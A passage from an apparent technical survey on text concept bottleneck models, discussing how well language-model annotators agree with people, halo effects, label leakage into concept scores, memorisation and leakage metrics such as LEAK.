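| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
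| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Who is in the wrong in an anecdote | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Irony | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

These values understate how much a model differs from people, because one of the three pairs of annotators in a mixed panel is still two humans. For loneliness, a panel value of 0.61 implies an alpha of about 0.46 between the best model and people, compared with 0.90 between people. For restaurant reviews, the same calculation gives about 0.82 between the best models and people, compared with 0.72 between people. Both estimates are rough, since replacing an annotator also changes the mix of labels.

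Models agree well with human annotators when the text states the judgement more or less openly, as reviews do, and also on some concepts that sound more abstract. Calderon and colleagues used 22 yes/no questions about how news articles on climate change frame the issue, for example as a conflict or as a moral question. The human annotators had backgrounds in social and political science and long training for the task, and any two of them agreed 79% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority on 80% of the questions and won against all four annotators.

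A model can agree poorly with annotators on a concept because the annotators hardly agree with each other, as with irony. It can still pass the test on such a concept, but passing means little. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model giving random answers starts to pass when human alpha is below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The irony dataset is right at this limit. Users should not expect an irony score to match their own judgement closely, whether a person or a model assigned it.

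People agreed almost perfectly on loneliness, so the concept is clear to them, but every model failed by a wide margin. The models also failed on persuasion, and greater capability didn't help. The panel's agreement fell to 0.06 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.18 with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. When people agree this well and models don't, the people probably share some knowledge or convention that the prompt doesn't express, but we can't tell what it is from the agreement figures alone.

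These results seem to conflict with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who found that language models agreed with three people about as often as the three agreed with each other. Thirteen language models, the three people and 165 crowd workers followed identical written instructions to decide whether texts fitted a concept. The study used 14 concepts, each from a different published political science study, and 100 texts per concept. The finding held for every model except one that was older and weaker. When agreement among the people fell, their agreement with the models fell too. The crowd workers did clearly worse than the models.

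Texts that divided the three people were also much more likely to divide the models and the crowd workers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes mainly from ambiguous texts and instructions, so a model that differs from a person isn't necessarily wrong. They also found that clearer instructions raised agreement, both among people and between people and models.

The conflict with the loneliness result may come from the restrictions Nakamura and colleagues placed on the human annotators. The three annotators were the researchers themselves, and they could not discuss difficult cases or look anything up. This makes the comparison fair, because the models couldn't either, but it also removes the training and discussion that normally help people agree, which probably lowers the human ceiling. The design resembles a text bottleneck in that the annotator receives only the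 concept record. But a user who reads "loneliness" in a bottleneck will interpret the word with everything they know, so a model that follows the record perfectly could still miss what the user means by it.

Nakamura and colleagues wrote the study's instructions from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, which was also one of the thirteen models they tested. Instructions that a model helped to write may be easier for models to follow. However, the researchers checked every part against the articles, and their main findings also held for three studies with the original, more detailed instructions, so any such advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result.

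### One average over many concepts

A single result for a whole list of concepts can hide failures on individual concepts. In one dataset from Calderon and colleagues' study, experts rated answers to queer teenagers' Reddit questions on ten qualities, such as sensitivity and completeness. GPT-4o passed the alternative annotator test over all ten qualities together. When each quality was tested separately, all six models passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other qualities every model failed. The failures were often on qualities that require emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation.

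Pooling answers across concepts can even produce a high kappa when agreement on each concept is no better than chance. Suppose that 95% of reviews mention the food and 5% mention the noise, and that an annotator always answers "mentioned" for food and "not mentioned" for noise. Its kappa is 0 for both concepts, because its answers reflect only which topics reviews usually cover. If a researcher pools the two sets of answers, half of the human answers are "mentioned", and so are half of the annotator's. The agreement expected by chance falls to 50%, the observed agreement is still 95%, and kappa is 0.90.

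The restaurant results may include some of this effect, because the 86% agreement among the crowd workers covers all four aspects together and reviewers presumably mention food much more often than noise. For a concept bottleneck, the solution is to report agreement for each concept next to its weight in the head. Poor agreement hardly affects the predictions if the concept's weight is near zero, but it makes the model's main explanation unreliable if the concept has the largest weight.

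Separate validation is labour-intensive, however. Having three people score 100 texts for each of 30 concepts takes 9,000 judgements, which is more work than having one person score all the Text Bottleneck Model's training texts on the same concepts. This probably explains why so many researchers validate only a few concepts, or all of them on only a few texts.

### Judging a score after seeing it

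A cheaper check is to show people the model's score and ask whether it is right. This usually gives a more favourable result than asking people to score the text themselves, even if they answer honestly. Suppose 70 of 100 reviews are clear and the other 30, like the review of the decent lamb, could reasonably get either of two scores. The model scores all the clear reviews correctly and gives each of the others one of its two reasonable scores. People who score the reviews without seeing the model's scores will match it on all 70 clear reviews and about half of the other 30, or 85% in total. People who see the model's scores first can accept all 100.

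Both numbers are correct. The 100% shows that the model's scores are defensible. The 85% shows how often a user would have given the same score, which matters more if the user will read a list of scores without the text. People may also be influenced by an answer they have already seen, or approve it because checking is tedious, which would inflate the 100% figure.

Sample size also matters. If a reviewer approves ten scores out of ten, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten scores in a row would all be right about one time in twenty. The studies described above avoided the problem of prior exposure because Ludan and colleagues had the students answer the concept questions themselves, and Nakamura and colleagues' three coders worked independently.

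### When people share the model's mistakes

Agreement with people can't reveal an error that people make too. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories, the ideal annotator under their test always gives the majority answer, even when the majority is wrong. Omar and colleagues state the same limitation for their own test. They also ran simulations in which people and the model tended to make the same wrong choice. In at least 95% of cases, their test still rejected models that made more errors than people, but it doesn't help find the shared tendency itself.

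The speed-dating study described earlier is a real example of a shared mistake. In restaurant reviews, the likely shared mistake is the halo effect, which could make people and the model agree very well on a food score that partly reflects the reviewer's overall impression of the evening.

The choice of annotators also affects which model outputs count as errors. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of chatbot conversations that people from 13 demographic groups had rated for safety. Four models passed the test when it used everyone's ratings. When the researchers ran it separately for each group, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. These failures should be read with some caution, because the annotators agreed little overall (alpha = 0.20) and a model that takes 13 tests will sometimes fail one by chance. But chance would not often make all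 three models fail in the same group.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between language models to choose which texts people should review. This should find ambiguous texts efficiently, because models tend to disagree with each other on the same texts that people do. But it will miss errors that all the models share. If they have all learned to treat a happy reviewer as evidence of good food, they will agree, and nobody will review those texts.

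Ambiguous texts can hide a model's systematic errors even when human readers are unbiased. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 reviews are clear about the food, and everybody, including the model, scores them correctly. The other 100 are so vague that each reader in effect guesses, and any two readers agree on half of them, which makes their overall agreement 95%. Now suppose that the model scores the vague reviews by the reviewer's general mood, giving +1 to happy reviewers and −1 to unhappy ones. It also agrees with each reader on half of the vague reviews and on 95% overall, so none of the tests described here would distinguish it from another human reader. But its food score would contain task leakage, which a researcher could find only by comparing the model's scores with the star ratings as well as with the human scores.

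## How does the task label get into concept scores?

The task label can get into concept scores through joint training of the scorer and the head, which rewards any score that helps the prediction, whatever the score is called. Debole and colleagues give the example of an image model that recognises men partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". GPT-4 gets no such reward in the Text Bottleneck Model, which doesn't train it on the star ratings or include them in its scoring instructions.

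The label can still affect concept scores in five ways. A concept may restate the task, so that scoring the concept amounts to predicting the label. The annotator's overall impression of a text may affect its score for every concept. The prompt may reveal the label. Someone may use the label to correct the scores afterwards. The language model may have memorised the text, or learned what happened after it, during training.

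Researchers have directly documented concept bottleneck models with concepts that restate the label and scores that are corrected using the label. The evidence on overall impressions and memory comes from language models that grade essays, compare answers or make forecasts, so we can only infer that it applies to concept scores. The best evidence on labels in the prompt is the wording of published prompts.

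### Concepts that restate the task

Ludan and colleagues checked the concepts that their system had generated for six datasets. Three of the researchers judged whether each concept had any of five faults, and the majority decided. They called a concept leaky if it directly performs the task. On average, 15% of the concepts were leaky, which made this the second most common fault after redundancy (25%). The judges had built the system themselves, and the 15% depends on how strictly they applied this definition. On Yelp reviews, for example, the error dropped sharply when the system added "Customer Recommendation". Whether a reviewer would recommend a place is close to, but not quite the same as, how many stars they gave it.

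Ludan and colleagues ran the system five times on the restaurant reviews and got mean squared errors of 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. The two runs with the lowest errors both had leaky concepts that restate the task, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". Five runs are too few to prove that these concepts caused the lower errors. But a concept that restates the rating should improve the predictions more than any other concept, so the system will tend to keep it.

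The system does little to keep the task label out of concept scores. Its prompt for repairing badly built concepts has six checks, and none covers whether a concept restates the task. The prompt's first example repairs the concept "review sentiment". The repair removes an overlap between "positive" and "somewhat positive" but keeps the concept, as a question about the overall sentiment towards the product.

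A score for "Overall Restaurant Quality" can be perfectly faithful and free of task leakage if it depends on the text only through overall quality. But "four stars, because the overall quality was good" explains almost nothing. This fault is easy to find by reading the list of concepts.

The task label's influence is harder to recognise when a concept is broad. In an example from Ludan and colleagues, GPT-4 scores a long Yelp review on "Price to Quality Ratio". It quotes praise for the sushi, interior, soup and drinks menu as possible evidence of good value, and complaints about the prices, missing waiter and undelivered water as possible evidence of poor value, then weighs the two lists. All of this has some bearing on what the reviewer got for the money, so GPT-4 arguably scored the concept as its description required. But a tally of everything a reviewer liked and disliked is also a good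 estimate of the star rating.

### An overall verdict that colours every score

The halo effect lets the task label influence an annotator's concept scores even if every concept on the list is specific. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces research on this effect in human raters back to 1920. Language models that evaluate texts, called judges, seem to have a similar problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews studies in which judges conflated separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

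*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the size of the effect. Twelve language models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scoring each essay on five separate skills. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data.

The five scores should correlate even without a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at most of the skills. To allow for this, Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the statistical model predicts 120 points out of 200 for two skills and the judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are 40. When a judge's residuals regularly go in the same direction on all five skills, a general impression is probably influencing all of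 the scores. Sunkavalli measured the halo effect as the average correlation between the residuals for different skills.

Halo averaged 0.264 across the twelve judges, and individual judges ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli had planned to compare this average with that of trained human raters of English school essays, which was 0.148. The judges' average was higher by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance. But the human average combined two very different sets of essays, one with almost no halo (0.00 to 0.07) and one with 0.26. The human raters had also scored different essays from the judges, in a different language and on different qualities.

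Sunkavalli therefore had the models score the English essays on the same qualities as the human raters and calculated halo for the models and raters together, which reversed the result.

| English essays | Median of the models | Range of the models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model in either set had more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli treats this analysis as the better estimate but still considers the question open. The human ratings were the same in both analyses, yet the human halo values rose from 0.00–0.26 in the original to 0.36–0.59 in this one, so the measure evidently depends heavily on which scores go into the calculation together. Sunkavalli also concedes that the second comparison followed an independent reviewer's criticism of the first,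 and that a result in the models' favour might not have led to a second comparison.

For a concept bottleneck, the amount of halo matters more than how it compares with people's, since even a human amount puts the general impression into the scores. Sunkavalli's figures don't transfer directly, because the judges gave all five scores in one reply, while the Text Bottleneck Model uses a separate query for each concept. Separate queries roughly halved the halo when Sunkavalli tried them on six of the models. How much halo reveals about the label also depends on the task. In a restaurant review, the general impression is almost the same thing as the star rating, so halo leaks the task label into the scores. If the task is to sort news articles into sport and business, an annotator's general impression of an article reveals little about its topic.

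In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer overall and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, with a separate call for each. If the halo effect were strong, a judge would tend to favour its preferred answer on every attribute, so judges with different preferences would also disagree about the attributes. Such judges still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that preferred the same answer. When two judges agreed on every attribute that could be compared, and there were at least 20 of these, they still preferred different answers in 14.5% of cases.

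The average hides large differences between attributes. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which one was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. This could be a halo effect on the attributes closest to overall quality, or the judges could equally have disagreed about which answer was correct and chosen a winner accordingly. Cao and colleagues did not test for halo, and the 85.9% covers only comparisons in which neither judge changed its answer when the two responses swapped places. That excludes many doubtful cases, where a general impression is most likely to decide the answer.

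More direct evidence on halo comes from a linear formula that Cao and colleagues fitted to predict each judge's overall choice from attribute judgements, much as a prediction head does. The formula was right about 82% of the time, whether it used the judge's own attribute judgements or a common set for all the judges. If a judge's own verdict had strongly influenced its attribute judgements, they should have predicted that verdict better than the common set did. This is decent evidence against a halo that differs from judge to judge, but it can't rule out one that all the judges share, since the common set would contain it too. In reviews a shared halo is more likely, because any annotator can tell whether the reviewer was happy.

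Ludan and colleagues' scoring prompt includes a precaution against the halo effect. In its worked example about build quality, a customer writes "Very disappointing", and the sample answer excludes this remark as an overall judgement unrelated to build quality. It is unclear whether one such example is enough to stop GPT-4 from counting "We will be back all the same" in favour of a restaurant's ambiance.

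### How much a small error can give away

The evidence points to a modest halo effect. To see how much damage one can do, suppose that half of a set of reviews are unhappy and half are happy, and that one concept is whether the reviewer mentions a wait. In each half, 40% of reviewers mention one, so the concept is independent of the label. Suppose also that the annotator's only error is to answer "yes" for 20% of the unhappy reviews that mention no wait.

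| | Unhappy reviews | Happy reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a wait | 40% | 40% |
| Annotator wrongly answers "yes" | 12% | 0% |
| Annotator answers "yes" in total | 52% | 40% |

The annotator is wrong on 20% of the remaining 60% of unhappy reviews, which is 12% of unhappy reviews and 6% of all reviews. It is therefore 94% accurate, with a kappa of 0.88, which most researchers would be very pleased with. Yet it answers "yes" for 52% of the unhappy reviews and only 40% of the happy ones. A prediction head that uses this score alone would estimate that a wait lowers the chance of a happy review by 12 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

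One such score is a poor guide to the label. Guessing "unhappy" for every "yes" and "happy" for every "no" is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But suppose the list has twenty irrelevant concepts, each as common as waits, and the annotator makes the same kind of error on each one independently. A happy review then gets 8 "yes" answers on average, and an unhappy one gets 10.4. The best rule is to guess "unhappy" if there are ten or more, which is right about 71% of the time. With a hundred such concepts, the best cutoff would be right almost 90% of the time. If the scores were correct, the same concepts would predict the label no better than a coin toss.

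The information adds up like this only if the errors are independent. A halo effect might produce all its errors in the same reviews. Suppose the annotator answers "yes" to everything in a fifth of the unhappy reviews and makes no errors in the rest. Each concept still has 94% accuracy, but the head can recognise only that fifth, and it is right about 60% of the time. Real annotators probably fall between these two cases. A head that has to learn its weights from a few hundred texts would also do somewhat worse than the best possible rule.

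### The task or the label in the prompt

If the annotator's input includes the label, every concept score can depend on it directly, without the annotator having to infer it from the reviewer's mood. This can happen when a researcher sends GPT-4 the rows of a review dataset and forgets to remove the column of star ratings. The scores will look very informative on the training texts, where the head learns its weights. New reviews don't have known star ratings yet, so their scores will lack this extra information and the weights will be wrong for them.

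The Text Bottleneck Model keeps the task labels out of the prompt that scores a concept. That prompt also leaves out what the scores are for and the numbers that the answers will be converted to. The labels do appear in the prompt that generates the concepts, which shows GPT-4 some texts with their labels and asks for a concept that could be associated with the label. This determines which questions GPT-4 will later answer about a text, but not how it answers them.

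A small training set can let accidental features of the labelled texts shape the list of concepts. When Ludan and colleagues reduced the training set to 50 restaurant reviews, predictions improved as the list grew to about five concepts, then got worse. The system had started to accept concepts that were too specific, such as "Menu Misrepresentation", which never appeared in the five runs with 250 reviews. The label information in such concepts fits only the training texts and doesn't help with new ones.

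The task label can still influence concept scores at the scoring step in two ways. First, a concept's description can reveal the task. An annotator that has to decide whether an article contains misleading information can guess that the task is to detect fake news, and it may then judge the article as a whole. Second, the writer of a text sometimes mentions the label. Ludan and colleagues print a scoring prompt with two Yelp reviews. In one, the reviewer can't decide how many stars to give a restaurant. In the other, a student praises a light-rail line but says she is taking off a star because the trains stop too early, which implies a four-star rating. GPT-4 reads this sentence whichever concept it is scoring. Deleting such sentences beforehand would be a simple precaution, although the tone of the rest would still suggest the rating.

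### Scores that the label corrects

Sun and colleagues deliberately use the label to change the concept scores. The similarity scores that their smaller model learns from are rough, so they first apply a step called Automatic Concept Correction. They ask ChatGPT for a separate list of concepts for each class, so every concept belongs to a class, such as "negative review". The correction keeps a text's score for a concept if the score is above zero and the concept belongs to the same class as the text. Otherwise it sets the score to 0.

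The table uses an invented review that praises the lobster's flavour and complains about the bill, with invented similarity scores. Its last two columns give the corrected scores for the same words under each of the two possible labels.

| Concept | Class | Similarity | Corrected if the label is negative | Corrected if the label is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavours | positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
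| Generous portions | positive | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Overpriced | negative | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rude staff | negative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The correction removes the praise for the lobster from the scores if the reviewer gave a low rating, and the complaint about the price if the rating was high. The corrected score for "Amazing flavours" therefore measures whether the review both praises the flavours and has a positive label. A reader can tell the label from which of the four corrected scores are above zero.

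The smaller model learns to reproduce these corrected scores. It doesn't receive the label of a new text, so it can't apply the correction. But it can learn to predict the label from the text, as an ordinary classifier does, and to encode that prediction across all its concept scores.

The correction raised accuracy on all four of Sun and colleagues' datasets, by 3.5 percentage points on average. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary network trained directly on the labels. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correction repairing faulty concept scores. But accuracy would also improve if the corrected scores predicted the label instead of measuring the concepts, and one would then expect them to do about as well as an ordinary classifier.

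The study's human evaluation doesn't show whether the correction made concept scores more faithful, because it didn't include the uncorrected model. People saw the texts with the highest scores for a concept and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the texts fitted it. The corrected model averaged 4.12, and a model trained on labels from a Llama language model averaged 2.75. People also had little chance of noticing texts whose scores the correction had wrongly set to 0, because these would rarely be among the highest-scoring ones.

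One experiment suggests that the concept scores keep some of their meaning. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from the trained model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about prices in 79% of those reviews. One reviewer had praised the lobster tails but complained about the price, and without "Overpriced", the prediction depended on "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes". The model had therefore given positive concepts some weight in a review it had classified as negative, which it would not have done if it had learned the correction perfectly.

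The harm the correction does depends on the task. One of the datasets, DBpedia, sorts texts into 14 topics. A concept for one topic will seldom fit a text on another, so 0 is usually the right score. Reviews are often mixed, and the correction then removes true information from their scores. Sun and colleagues applied the correction to the scores of an embedding model, but it would have the same effect on scores from GPT-4.

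### Texts and outcomes that the model remembers

A language model's training data may include the texts it later scores. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, studied lookahead bias, which occurs when the training data also contains the outcome and a model that should predict using only past information draws on what it has read about the future. They tested for it with events that nobody could have predicted from the given information, so correct predictions point to memory. They found the bias when models predicted companies' risk factors from earnings call transcripts and election winners from candidates' biographies.

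*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how a model acquires such knowledge about share prices. The training data contain both the news that a company has announced a loan and later articles about the market's reaction, so the model learns that a sharp rise followed the announcement. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) estimates how likely each prompt is to have occurred in the model's training data, then tests whether forecasts are more accurate for the likelier prompts, which would mean that memory is helping.

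Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state that a test of predictions is valid only if the model's training data and the researcher's dataset don't overlap. They also found that language models appear to have trained on datasets that economists use. One of their examples is a set of descriptions of US Congress bills, such as a bill to revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park. The researcher wants to predict whether each bill passed its chamber.

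Suppose a concept bottleneck predicts whether a bill will pass, and one of its concepts is whether the bill would appeal to both parties. If the annotator has memorized that the Crater Lake bill passed, it might give the bill a higher score on this concept than the one-line description justifies. If this happened with many bills, the head would put a large weight on appeal to both parties, and a reader would draw a conclusion about Congress that came partly from the vote outcomes the annotator had memorized.

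None of these studies measured concept scores, so this remains a conjecture. The effect may well be weaker for concepts than for forecasts, because answering a question about a bill's wording doesn't require saying what happened to the bill. It would also be harder to notice, because a concept score looks like the result of reading the text, so researchers have less reason to suspect memory than they do with a forecast.

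A model that saw the CEBaB restaurant reviews and their star ratings in training could remember that a review gave four stars and use that when scoring the food.

If halo leads an annotator to score the food by the reviewer's mood, the annotator will do the same with new reviews, so the bottleneck will predict as well as it did in testing, but its explanations will still be wrong. The annotator can remember labels only for texts in its training data, so if those labels help, the bottleneck will be more accurate in testing than in use.

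Telling the model to ignore what it knows about the future does not work reliably, and *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* discusses the limits of such prompts. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with either fixed, public weights or time-stamped training data, and testing it on documents published after the model. Comparing older and newer documents also gives a rough check on an existing bottleneck. If it predicts ratings much better for old reviews than for reviews written after the annotator's training ended, the annotator's memory of the old reviews is a likely reason, unless the reviews themselves have changed.

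## How is hidden label information measured?

Researchers first measured task leakage in image models with soft scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to several papers from 2021, including one by Mahinpei and colleagues and one by Margeloiu and colleagues. These scores can match their concepts well and still reveal more about the task label than the concepts do. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that sequential training, where the scorer learns before the head does, leaks about as much as joint training. So a scorer can leak label information even if it wasn't trained to predict the label.

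### How an accurate score can contain the label

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has two yes/no concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least one concept is present. Suppose the scorer gives concept 1 a score of 0.9 whenever it is present. When it is absent, the score is 0.4 if concept 2 is present and 0.1 if it isn't. With a cutoff of 0.5, the scorer is right about concept 1 every time. But the label is "no" only when the score is 0.1, so a head with a cutoff of 0.25 can predict the label from concept 1's score alone.

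These numbers are invented, but Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on the task. In a model with hard scores and separate training, the raw scores for the first concept mostly lay near 0 and 1. In a jointly trained model with soft scores, they also varied with the second concept and the label, although concept accuracy was practically the same. When training put little weight on the concept labels, the scores followed the task label more closely than the concept. Across several datasets, putting more weight on the concept labels reduced the leakage but never removed it, and more leakage remained with raw, unbounded scores than with probabilities.

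### Mutual information

To compare what a score reveals with what it should reveal, we need a measure of information. The usual one starts from entropy, *H*, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits. A label that is "high" or "low" with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. If we learn something that makes one answer 80% likely, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain. The mutual information between a score and a label is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label when we learn the score:

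*I*(score; label) = *H*(label) − *H*(label, once the score is known)

In the earlier set of 1,000 imaginary reviews, half the ratings were high and the food matched the rating 80% of the time. The true food quality therefore gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information about the rating. Mutual information measures any pattern, including ones that a correlation would miss. It doesn't depend on direction, so a food score that is always reversed has the same mutual information with the rating as a correct one.

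Parisini and colleagues define task leakage as the excess of the score's information over the true concept's. With *c* for the true concept, *ĉ* for its score and *y* for the task label, the leakage of one concept is

max(0, *I*(*ĉ*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*))

Dividing by *H*(*y*) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the model's overall figure is the average over its concepts. For inter-concept leakage, they compare what two scores reveal about each other with what the two true concepts do:

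max(0, *I*(*ĉ*₁; *ĉ*₂)/√(*H*(*ĉ*₁)*H*(*ĉ*₂)) − *I*(*c*₁; *c*₂)/√(*H*(*c*₁)*H*(*c*₂)))

In the example with two concepts, suppose each is present half the time, independently of the other. The true concept 1 then accounts for 38% of the uncertainty about the label, while its score accounts for 100%, so the task leakage is 0.62. The true concepts carry no information about each other, but a score of 0.1 or 0.4 for concept 1 shows whether concept 2 is present. If the scores for concept 2 are correct yes/no answers, the inter-concept leakage is 0.41.

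Parisini and colleagues tested how well two leakage scores, task leakage and inter-concept leakage, track the damage that leakage does when someone corrects the concept scores. They replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true values and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true values. Two of the models predicted the concepts and the label almost perfectly before correction. Afterward, one matched the head trained on true values and the other was 67 percentage points worse. The leakage scores distinguished these two models even though their original accuracy was nearly the same. Across eight versions of five datasets, task leakage had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the damage, and inter-concept leakage did somewhat worse on most of them. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, had correlations from −0.06 to 0.82. It was also well above zero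 for models with hard scores and separate training, which by design can't leak.

That last guarantee doesn't carry over to a language model, whose hard scores can leak just as the sentiment annotator's do.

### Leakage that noise hides

The formula for task leakage counts a score as poorly learned, and sets its leakage to 0, if the score gives less information about the label than the true concept does. But a score can be both noisy and leaky. For example, a fourth, distracted annotator of the 1,000 reviews might get the food wrong in 10% of the reviews where food and rating agree, and in 30% of those where they conflict. The reviewer's mood clearly influences this annotator, yet the formula sets its leakage to 0, because its other errors destroy more information about the rating than the mood adds, leaving its score less informative than the true food quality.

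A better measure is how much the annotator's score still helps to predict the rating once we hold the true concept fixed, for example among reviews that people labelled as good food. This is the conditional mutual information *I*(*ĉ*; *y* | *c*). It is the same idea as the minimality condition of Almudévar and colleagues, with the rating in place of the whole input.

| Annotator | Information about the rating (bits) | Excess over the true concept | Information beyond the true concept |
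|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Near-perfect | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Distracted | 0.24 | 0 | 0.03 |

The distracted annotator passes the test in the middle column but fails the one in the last column. The careless annotator passes both, as it should, because its errors are unrelated to the rating.

Conditioning on the human label also raises false alarms, for example when a yes/no label covers a graded concept, as with the superb and the decent lamb. Suppose the reviews labelled "good food" are split equally between the two, and 95% of the superb half and 65% of the decent half give a high rating. A soft score that separates the halves gives 0.11 bits about the rating beyond the human label, more than the 0.07 bits from the near-perfect annotator.

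Mistakes in the human labels cause a similar false alarm. If the annotator is always right and a single human reader is wrong at random in 10% of reviews, the annotator's score gives about 0.10 bits beyond the reader's label, because it is the more accurate food score. Using the majority of three such readers reduces this to 0.03 bits. The subtraction in Parisini and colleagues' formula also produces both false alarms. Finer human labels and several readers per text make either measure more trustworthy.

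Averaging over concepts can also make leakage look negligible. In the earlier example, where the true concept was irrelevant to the label, the 94%-accurate score for waits has a task leakage of only 0.01. The average over a hundred such scores is also 0.01, even though a head using all of them could predict the label correctly almost 90% of the time.

### LEAK, step by step

Debole and colleagues use a measure they call LEAK, which applies to groups of concepts and requires the true concept values.

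1. Calculate the correlation between each true concept and the task label, and order the concepts from the weakest correlation to the strongest.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts in this order, beginning with ℓ = 1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from their true values, and another that predicts it from the model's scores for the same concepts.
3. Measure both classifiers with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's to get the gap.
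4. Repeat for every ℓ up to the total number of concepts, *k*. Count negative gaps as 0 and average.
5. Divide by the average distance between the true-value classifiers' F1 and a perfect 1.

The order matters because the least relevant concepts should barely help predict the label. If their scores predict it well, the scores must contain information that the concepts don't.

Take a list of three concepts for restaurant reviews, with invented results:

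| Concepts used | F1 with true values | F1 with the model's scores | Gap | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Parking, noise | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Parking, noise, food | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0 |

The average counted gap is 0.22 / 3 = 0.073. The true values fall short of 1 by 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, or 0.367 on average. LEAK is 0.073 / 0.367 = 0.20, so the scores make up a fifth of the average shortfall. The model as a whole predicts slightly worse than the true concepts would, so comparing only the full lists would have missed the leak in the parking score.

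LEAK can detect many small leaks that add up, because the classifiers use several scores together. It still misses a leak that is smaller than the information lost through errors, because the gap is then negative.

### Three image datasets and five kinds of model

Debole and colleagues applied LEAK to models that learn their concepts from vision-language models, which link images with text. They used three image collections with human or built-in concept labels. The first has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red floor", and the task is to detect whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object. The second, CelebA, has celebrity faces with 39 concepts, such as "wearing necktie", and the task is to predict gender. The third is the set of photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used.

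One model learned from the true concept labels. Two others, LaBo and the Label-free CBM, used similarity scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. A fourth, VLG-CBM, used the object detector Grounding DINO. For the fifth, Debole and colleagues asked a small vision-language model, LLaVA-Phi3, whether each concept was present. All five used the same concept lists, taken from the datasets, so the choice of concepts can't explain the differences between them.

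Machine annotation quality varied a great deal. On the birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its "present" answers that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of present concepts it found). On the faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On the generated scenes, the best overall was CLIP, with about 0.3 for both. These scores were probably low because generated scenes differ from the photographs these systems learned from.

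Each cell below gives the F1 on the task label, the concept AUC and LEAK. Concept AUC is the probability that a picture with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, averaged over concepts, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of the concept labels | Generated scenes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
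| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

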